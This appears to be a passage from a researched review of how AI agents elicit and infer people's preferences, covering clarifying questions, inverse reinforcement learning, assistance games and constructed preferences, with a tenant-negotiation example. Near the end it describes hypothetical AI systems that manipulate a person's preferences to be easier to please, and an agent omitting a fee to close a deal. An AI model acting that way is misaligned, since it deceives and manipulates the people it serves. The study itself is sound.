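*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) started with written profiles of film viewers. A large model turned each profile into questions and answers, then deleted the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produced a training example that paired the incomplete profile with the question that would fill the gap. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to start with broad questions about genre and move on to directors and special effects. It then asked simulated viewers up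 to ten questions each. Training raised the overlap in wording between the recovered and true profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But like information gain, this score counts any recovered detail, even one that wouldn't change which film to recommend.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tried to reward a language model for learning what matters. They broke detailed image descriptions into separate facts, weighted each by importance, and hid some of them, more often the important ones. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own. Its reward was the share of the hidden information it recovered. The model couldn't tell when some simulated users would run out of patience, so it had an incentive to ask its most valuable questions first.

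In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on programming and research tasks whose instructions they had made vague. They rewarded it for completing the task and for following the user's preferences about the interaction, such as having all questions at the start. They also penalised it for questions the user couldn't easily answer. The penalty was zero if the original, precise instructions contained the answer, 0.1 if the simulated user couldn't answer, and 0.5 if answering would take extra work, such as reading through code.

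On a test of finding the right part of a program to change, training raised the agent's accuracy score from 39 to 56, about the same as GPT-5's. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user rose from 44% to 76%, compared with 37% for GPT-5. Without the penalty for user effort, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't easily answer, and it was slightly less accurate.

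An agent can also learn how someone likes to work with it. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defined 31 such preferences, including how often to ask for confirmation and how much to explain. Simulated users hinted at one preference without stating it. When four models received a record of an earlier interaction and instructions to infer the preference, their scores rose by an average of 18.5% for matching it and 7.6% for user experience. The gain in matching ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

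Those scores came from the same four models acting as judges. Five volunteers rated 20 of the interactions, and their ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.52 to 0.78. The models' ratings therefore seem to reflect something people notice, but *PrefIx* doesn't show that anyone using these agents would be happier with them.

### Do results with simulated users carry over to people?

Language models sometimes question people well. M R and colleagues tested their trained model in a preregistered study with 76 people, who had to describe a reference image well enough for the system to recreate it. The trained model produced closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. But the participants could look at the image they were describing, whereas a tenant has no picture of the ideal flat and may not yet have settled preferences.

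The programming agent's results were more mixed. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience rate three agents on 100 tasks. The trained agent scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, people thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, even though training penalized them. Some participants complained that its questions were generic, or that it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The researchers partly attributed this to simulated users poorly estimating how much effort a question takes.

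In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical chat assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. On an automated benchmark, using a larger model to play the user didn't help. The study covered general conversation with a small assistant, so the exact figures may not apply to preference interviews.

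One likely reason for the gap is that simulated users are too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less often when things went wrong, and often gave the agent higher ratings.

Simulated users are still useful for testing many designs cheaply, but how far to trust them depends on the subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that tests with simulated users could predict which interview methods would work better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements.

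### Ask or guess?

Every question takes effort to answer, but an agent that doesn't ask has to guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice with n yes-or-no preferences. The agent asks about k of them, guesses the rest, and gets B wrong. The person's utility is

U = n − k − B

so answering a question costs as much as a wrong guess. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each person departs from their group's usual answer on any given preference with probability p. The agent knows how common each group is, but not which one the person belongs to.

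Suppose a flat-hunting agent has ten such details to settle, nine tenants in ten belong to the larger group, and p is 0.1. If the agent asks nothing and guesses the majority's answers, it gets one detail wrong on average for a majority tenant and nine for a minority tenant. If it instead asks about one detail and assumes that the tenant belongs to the group the answer suggests, it picks the right group 90% of the time. On average, it then gets 8.1 of the other nine details right if it picked the right group and 0.9 if it picked the wrong one. For either kind of tenant, the agent would therefore get an average of 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38 of those nine details right.

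| Policy | Majority tenant | Minority tenant | Average tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An agent that maximises average utility would ask no questions, which serves the minority tenant very badly. If the groups were the same size, one question would raise average utility from 5 to 7.38. Asking is also less useful when people in the same group differ a lot, because one answer is then a poor guide to the others.

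The case for asking nothing is weaker if questions carry a small penalty and the agent can use each answer to decide whether to ask another. Suppose a question is only 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking exactly one still lowers the average slightly, to 8.08. But if the agent asks a second question whenever the first answer is unusual for the majority, the average rises to 8.58. The minority tenant gets 7.3 instead of 1, and the majority tenant loses less than 0.3. Park and colleagues fix the number of questions in advance, so their analysis leaves out this option.

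The researchers also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, again with a penalty of 0.3 per question. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As they gave more weight to the people whom the guesses served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. The agent in that test had accurate information about the population, but a language model may be wrong about what most people want, and its guesses could then serve even the majority badly.

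### How does a model know when to stop?

Many of these systems use a preset rule for when to stop asking questions. GATE and OPEN stopped after five minutes. Montazeralghaem and colleagues stopped after ten questions or when the recovered profile matched the true one, though such a match can't be checked with a real person. CLIPR leaves the decision to the model, whose prompt tells it to finish when it has "learned enough". That is flexible, but a model that overlooks an issue may also fail to see that it needs to ask another question.

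Training can make the decision to ask less arbitrary. The model that M R and colleagues trained takes a separate step after each answer to decide whether to ask another question. When instructions were vague, the programming agent asked questions in half of its sessions before training and in all of them afterward, and it still seldom asked when instructions were precise. Both agents learned from simulated users, though, and a real tenant may be less patient or have more unusual tastes.

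A tenant's agent could instead ask a language model's questions and use the stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues, which would end the questioning once the tenant's expected loss from a wrong choice is small enough. OPEN already keeps the probabilities needed to calculate that loss. The agent would still miss the night worker's need for quiet if noise wasn't on the list, so it should probably ask at least one open-ended question before it stops.

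## What can an agent learn from a person's behaviour?

The tenant may have little patience for questions, but an agent can also learn what they want from the listings they save, the viewings they book and the leases they have signed. Economists call the idea that choices show preferences "revealed preference", and associate it mainly with Paul Samuelson. If the tenant could have had the short-lease deal but took the low-rent deal, they presumably care more about low rent than a short lease. The tenant provides this evidence without extra effort, and a signed lease is harder to fake than an answer. But the inference assumes that the tenant knew about both deals and chose sensibly.

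### From actions to rewards

Most behaviour is harder to interpret than a choice between two leases, because people often do things to get something later. For example, a tenant who takes two buses across town to view a flat probably puts up with the journey because they like the flat.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to account for this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores each step, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The total reward corresponds to the utility of a contract.

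Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Many more realistic rewards fit too. If the tenant picks the low-rent deal from the landlord's three offers, the choice fits any weights that put more on rent than on the lease. With a weight of 0.3 on the date, the weight on rent could be 0.36 or 0.69.

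Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to narrow the set of possible rewards. They favoured rewards that made the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also favoured simple rewards that are zero in most situations.

Sometimes it doesn't matter which reward the program finds. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can do nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward function. But the reward does matter for a negotiating agent, which will face offers that the tenant has never considered. Suppose the landlord offers 1,100 for 6 months as an alternative to 1,000 for 24. A tenant who puts a weight of 0.69 on rent should refuse the new offer, and one who puts 0.36 on it should accept.

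### Allowing for mistakes

Real people also act inconsistently, so a method that expects perfect choices may find no sensible reward that fits. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every course of action some probability. Among all the probability distributions that match the observed behaviour on average, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds as little as possible to what the data show. In its usual form, the result is

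P(choice) ∝ exp(β U(choice))

With two options, this is the same as the logistic response model, with β instead of γ measuring how reliably the person chooses. At a β of 7.3, the rent-focused tenant would choose the low-rent deal 69% of the time, the middle deal 23% and the short-lease deal 8%. The program looks for the utility function that makes the observed choices most likely.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned the route preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. They used these preferences to predict a driver's next turn, route to a known destination, and destination from the first part of the route.

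Some behaviour that looks like a mistake may have reasons the observer can't see. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose the best route and seem random only because nobody else can see all their reasons. Maximum-entropy learning is a special case of this approach. An agent may need to respond in opposite ways to a mistake and to a choice made for a hidden reason. If the tenant turned down a cheap flat by mistake, the agent should look for another like it, but not if they turned it down because the stairwell smelled of damp.

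Even with plenty of data, the agent can't tell whether the tenant has a strong preference or chooses carefully. Suppose the tenant picks the better of two deals 65% of the time. A utility gap of 0.3 with a β of 2 predicts this rate, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) is about 0.65. A gap of 0.1 with a β of 6 predicts the same rate, because only the product of the gap and β affects the tenant's choices.

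A wrong β matters less if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because all the gaps grow or shrink together and the agent still ranks the deals correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this also holds for sequences of actions. But the agent would still misjudge how much a better deal is worth compared with the effort of another question.

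The problem is more serious when β varies from one choice to another. Suppose the tenant cares equally about a cut in rent and a shorter lease, with a gap of 0.3 for each. They compare rents carefully, with a β of 6, and pick the lower one 86% of the time, but they only skim the lease terms, with a β of 2, and pick the shorter one 65% of the time. An agent that assumes a β of 6 throughout will estimate the lease gap at 0.1, a third of its true size, and will give up the shorter lease for too little in return.

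### Can an agent separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

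p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A tenant who always takes the low-rent deal might want low rent and choose well. They could also hate low rent and reliably choose what they hate, or have no preferences and take low-rent deals out of habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

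An agent that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can still be wrong about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that this favours some of the wrong answers. One is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which makes every action the person takes perfectly rational. A realistic account of the person's preferences and biases is probably longer than either of these, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this and do not prove it.

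Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If you take a program for a sensible planner and reward and put a minus sign in front of both, the new program predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his cards are better because he seems confident. Either explanation fits her call, though the goals are opposites.

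In practice, nobody would seriously suppose that a tenant reliably chooses what they hate, but observers rule this out using what they already believe about people. Milder versions of the problem are common. Someone who keeps renewing the lease on a flat they complain about may like it more than they admit, or may keep putting off the search for a better one. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

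### What happens if the response model is slightly wrong?

Most systems avoid this problem by assuming a response model, so it matters how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate found that if the agent assumes perfect choices, any error in that assumption can lead it to the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. A close relative of the maximum-entropy formula, which assumes that people are more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value, is less sensitive to error. With this model, an agent can identify the person's best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. To rank all the alternatives correctly, the agent must have everything in the model right except β. A negotiating agent needs that ranking because the landlord may refuse the tenant's favourite deal.

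The agent can get the discount rate wrong, which is how much less a person values something because it comes later. Suppose the tenant picks a flat with the first month free, worth 1,100, over a quieter flat on a 24-month lease. An agent that assumes the tenant values all months equally will conclude that quiet is worth less than 46 a month to them. If the tenant actually values each month 10% less than the one before, the choice shows only that quiet is worth less than about 120 a month.

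Skalse and Abate (2024) proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen because some reward functions contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel out at exactly one discount rate. At a slightly different rate, they leave a remainder that can outweigh everything else in the reward function. Small errors about what each action leads to can have the same effect. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct result.

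These worst cases don't show how often an ordinary agent would go so badly wrong. The tenant's agent considers only a few issues with weights between 0 and 1, which should exclude many of the strangest reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that such limits may help, as long as the person's true reward function stays within them.

### What can an agent add to the evidence?

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the agent "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, because they often agree on when somebody else has made a mistake. An agent might assume that a tenant who signs a lease in a hurry and regrets it the next morning chose badly. Without an assumption like this, the agent could only treat the regret as more behaviour to explain.

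Researchers can also build known biases into the response model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work on people who are averse to risk or put too much weight on the present. It also cites an empirical study in which poor response models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more realistic, which is more encouraging than the worst-case proofs. Learning the response model from data has proved harder.

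Seeing the same person in several settings helps too. If the tenant has chosen flats in both a cheap town and an expensive one, fewer sets of weights will fit both choices. The agent still can't separate preferences from biases that affect the tenant's choices in every setting, so it may need to ask. The tenant might explain that they signed because they had one day left to find somewhere, which the agent couldn't have learned from the signature alone.

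### Assistance games

So far the tenant has behaved as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person knows that the agent is learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name in its title. Both players try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the agent.

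Suppose the tenant first needs a room for a month and picks it while the agent watches. The agent will then choose one of the landlord's three deals for the tenant. At first, it considers the tenant equally likely to be rent-focused or lease-focused. An average room is worth 0.65 to either kind of tenant. A cheap room is worth 0.6 to a rent-focused tenant and 0.3 to a lease-focused one, while a room with flexible terms is worth 0.3 to a rent-focused tenant and 0.6 to a lease-focused one. A tenant who thinks only about the room takes the average one, so the agent learns nothing and the deal it chooses has an expected utility of 0.65. A rent-focused tenant who takes the cheap room gives up 0.05 on the room, but the agent can then infer that the tenant is rent-focused and pick the low-rent deal, worth 0.8, so the tenant's total utility from the room and the deal rises from 1.3 to 1.4.

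The agent has to understand what the tenant is doing. If it assumed that tenants always take the room they like best, it could not explain why a tenant chose the cheap room, which neither kind of tenant likes best. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve such games. In its solutions, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

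Early experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network uses the person's actions so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through ways the game could continue before it acts.

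The researchers compared eight simulated builders for training the assistant. Two of them tried to maximise reward, one almost perfectly and one with some randomness, much as the formula of Ziebart and colleagues assumes. These two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people managed 25%, and the assistants trained with them did worst. In this study, the best assistants were trained with more realistic response models, which combined planning with imitation of real people, based on 18 recorded sessions with five players.

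With one of these builders, the trained assistant placed about 26% of the house itself and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build a house alone and with three different helpers. They rated the helpers out of 5:

| Helper | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Program trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 |

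People also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others. A tenant's agent has a harder job in some ways. The players had a blueprint in front of them, and each block they placed revealed part of it. The assistant could also undo its mistakes more easily than an agent could undo a signed lease.

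Work in 2026 extended the idea to conversation and to long relationships. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a chat as an assistance game, in which the assistant weighs asking a clarifying question against acting on what it already knows. After each move a person makes, the robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates its beliefs about which shape they want to build. The right conclusion depends on the strategy the robot thinks the person is following.

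In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who work together many times. They gave both of them efficient methods that, in the long run, guarantee about 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy would earn. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The guarantee holds only if the person follows a method too, and few tenants would do so.

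### Why clicks and time spent can mislead

Much of the behaviour that companies record was never meant to inform anyone. The tenant might spend an hour scrolling through penthouses they don't intend to rent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such browsing to eating crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, although the guest would rather the host took the crisps away.

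In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item on a website, there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. Each item it wants is worth v on average, and doing something else instead would be worth W. With probability p, an item also hooks the impulsive side, and the person moves on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful side has had enough. If the person visits at all, the average length of a session and its average net utility are

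T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the thoughtful side wants. The second covers the time the person spends unable to stop. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that an item hooks the person (p) | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

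As the items become harder to resist, sessions get longer and the person gets less out of them. The longest sessions leave the person with nothing, and if the items became any harder to resist, the person would stop visiting. But a session of 14 items can also be a good sign. If p were 0 and the site had raised q to about 0.93 with more interesting items, the average session would also last 14 items, and the person would gain 7. An agent can't use session length alone to tell the two cases apart.

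A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that engagement is always misleading, and suggest combining it with other data about what people value. Their model also assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. That assumption seems reasonable for crisps, but an agent that applied it everywhere might never let the tenant pay extra for a balcony.

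### Does behaviour match what people say they want?

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tested whether a language model could work out people's attitudes to shopping. The model predicted how strongly each of 46 people would agree with 12 statements, one of which was that they usually do a lot of research before buying. On a scale from 1 to 5, the predictions were off by 0.94 on average, which the paper converts to an accuracy of 76.6%. Two simpler methods scored about 72%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a program that always predicted 3 would score 70% if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale.

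*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people said they valued in a chatbot's answers with how they rated actual answers. It uses data from 1,396 people who said in a survey how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities were.

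People who said they valued a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text-based measure of that quality. They did favour chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. So part of the apparent gap between what people say they value and how they rate answers may come from how researchers measure qualities like creativity. Specific comments were more informative. Chen and colleagues found that length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation.

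Knowing more about an individual improved predictions of which answers they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of what people in general like. Chen and colleagues also describe a follow-up with 530 of the same people two years later, in which training a model on one person's preferences brought only marginal gains. Participants did differ consistently in how they weighted several features, especially length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate those weights well, and few tenants have signed even six leases.

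## What if the person does not yet know what they want?

Someone renting for the first time may never have thought about what a shorter lease is worth to them. If an agent asks, they will probably work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists call this constructing a preference. It is a problem for the agent because the way it asks can change the answer.

### When the answer depends on the question

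The classic evidence comes from gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

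Someone with a single utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. In a second experiment, students instead said how much they would pay for each bet. In a third, 14 students played the bets for money, after receiving careful instructions and reminders of their earlier answers.

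| Experiment | Students | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of occasions on which students made that choice. Random mistakes can't explain the pattern. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet. If the reversals in the first experiment came only from mistakes, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it is never more than 0.25.

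Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. When pricing, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point. In the second experiment, the relative size of the two prizes affected only the students' prices, and the amounts they could lose affected only their choices.

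In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student was asked three times to choose between two bets. Each time he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but he finally priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either bet. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this trick. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

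A tenant could be inconsistent in a similar way. They might choose the short-lease deal over the low-rent one, which is 200 a month cheaper, and then say they would pay at most 120 a month extra for the shorter lease. The choice implies that the shorter lease matters more to them than saving 200 a month, and the price implies the opposite. A Bayesian agent that treats every inconsistency as random error would not notice the problem. If it asked only for prices, more answers would make it more confident in the weights those prices imply.

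Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, says such reversals challenge the idea that equivalent ways of asking should give the same answer. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people can process only so much information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and use different strategies for different tasks. But according to Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people do have more basic values, from which they work out specific preferences.

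### Do preferences settle with experience?

Many preferences are more stable than these experiments suggest. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of a parent buying a first pushchair, who notices that some are heavier than others but isn't sure whether heavier is better. A parent who has already owned a heavy one knows they want a light one. The paper cites Fischhoff (1991) to support the view that people construct preferences in unfamiliar areas and rely on more settled ones in familiar areas.

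Researchers tested how preferences settle using unpleasant noises, which few people have preferences about. The noises differed in loudness, length and how much the listener earned. Of 84 students, some only read descriptions at first, some also heard the noises, and others chose between pairs. Preferences settled fastest among students who faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. An agent could use this by showing a new tenant a few difficult choices between flats before it estimates how much each feature matters to them.

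Reversals can also shrink with practice. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993), people priced bets in an auction. After five rounds, their bids were generally consistent with their choices, and reversals were no longer more common in one direction. Pricing bets alone for five rounds gave different results, so the market seems to have mattered. Few tenants get that much practice before signing a lease. Money and gambling experience are not always enough to prevent reversals. They persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic's students played for money, and *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by the same researchers, also reports them among casino customers in Las Vegas.

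How long a constructed preference lasts is less clear. *The Synthesis of Preference* reports Simonson's criticism that most experiments measure only immediate effects. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which constructed preferences lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes. *Preference construction and preference stability* argues that construction and stability are compatible, so even a lasting preference may have begun as a construction.

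### Helping someone form a preference

Most systems that ask clarifying questions assume the person can answer them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a different user model, CoPref. It borrows three categories from economics, based on what someone needs before they can form a preference about a feature.

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Example for the flat |
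|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The highest rent they can afford |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How much daylight is enough |
| Credence | An explanation | A break clause, which lets the tenant end the lease early |

In CoPref, a user starts with preferences about only a few features and forms a preference about another when the agent mentions it in a way that suits that type of feature. Asking whether the tenant wants a break clause doesn't help if they have never heard of one. Examples and explanations also work for search features, which a user can judge before choosing, but examples don't work for credence features, which are hard to judge even after use.

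To check whether people fit this description, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This is encouraging, but any written preference counted, even one the person might have changed the next day. Different people also needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to explain.

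Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which an agent helps simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent and shopper succeed only if the shopper picks the target.

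When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to talk to the shopper, the team succeeded only 27.6% of the time. Team scores for all five models were as follows:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
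| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Good questions alone would not have been enough, because shoppers needed examples or explanations to form preferences about some features. GPT-5.2's teams averaged 27.7% across the three catalogues in this setting, compared with 57.0% when shoppers could form every preference just by answering a question. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. They showed examples, but often described them using only features the shopper had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said clearly.

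GPT-4.1 mini, a small and older model, had the best average. It typically used all five turns, and by the end its shoppers had formed more of their preferences than any other model's shoppers. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and spent more effort searching. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its teams' average rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the shopper's past ratings didn't help the two models the researchers gave it to.

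CoPref is easier for agents than real life in some ways, since one example or explanation is always enough and shoppers never forget a preference or change their mind. Other parts of the test are harsh. The program that interprets the agent's messages identified questions correctly only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have earned no credit. The average film shopper has potential preferences about 88 features, and choosing a different film counts as a failure even if the shopper would have liked it just as much. All five models are also out of date. The scores are therefore better evidence of what these agents neglected than of how often an agent today would disappoint a real shopper.

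Another simplification is that the target item fixes what the shopper will want before the conversation starts, so an explanation can reveal a preference but never change it. This matters more for a tenant's agent, because real explanations can do both. For example, hearing about a break clause might make a tenant happy to sign for 24 months. An agent rewarded for closing deals quickly could get the same result by mentioning the clause but not the fee for using it.

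### Which version of the person should the agent serve?

Suppose the landlord withdraws every offer except the short-lease deal. It is worth 0.5 to the rent-focused tenant, who would get 0.55 by walking away. But the agent could talk at length about the misery of long leases until the tenant becomes lease-focused. The deal would then be worth 0.8 to them and, assuming walking away is still worth 0.55, they would gladly sign it. The agent has made a mistake by the tenant's original preferences but done well by their new ones.

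Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A person's state of mind, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines their reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI's total reward is then

U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is what the AI does. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use.

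One obvious approach is to score each outcome by what the person wants at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have a similar incentive. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if the person would be easier to satisfy after changing, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always change them. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait gets clicks immediately.

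They compare eight possible targets, and all have problems:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can gain by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | It can stop them from changing their mind |
| The person they would have become without the AI | It can't aim for improvements on that path, and may still influence them badly |
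| The person at each moment, without altering how they would have changed | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still works, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of the person, selected as the correct one | Somebody has to select it |
| Every version, leaving none worse off than without the AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

The last target is less restrictive in the flat example. With all three deals available again, the low-rent deal is worth only 0.5 to a lease-focused tenant, and the short-lease deal is worth only 0.5 to a rent-focused one. The middle deal is worth 0.65 to both, more than walking away, so it is the only one that meets the target. It protects the tenant whichever preference they end up with, but they give up 0.15 in value if they stay rent-focused.

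These examples are small and invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how each action would change the person. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because choosing a target is hard even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Are informed preferences the right target?

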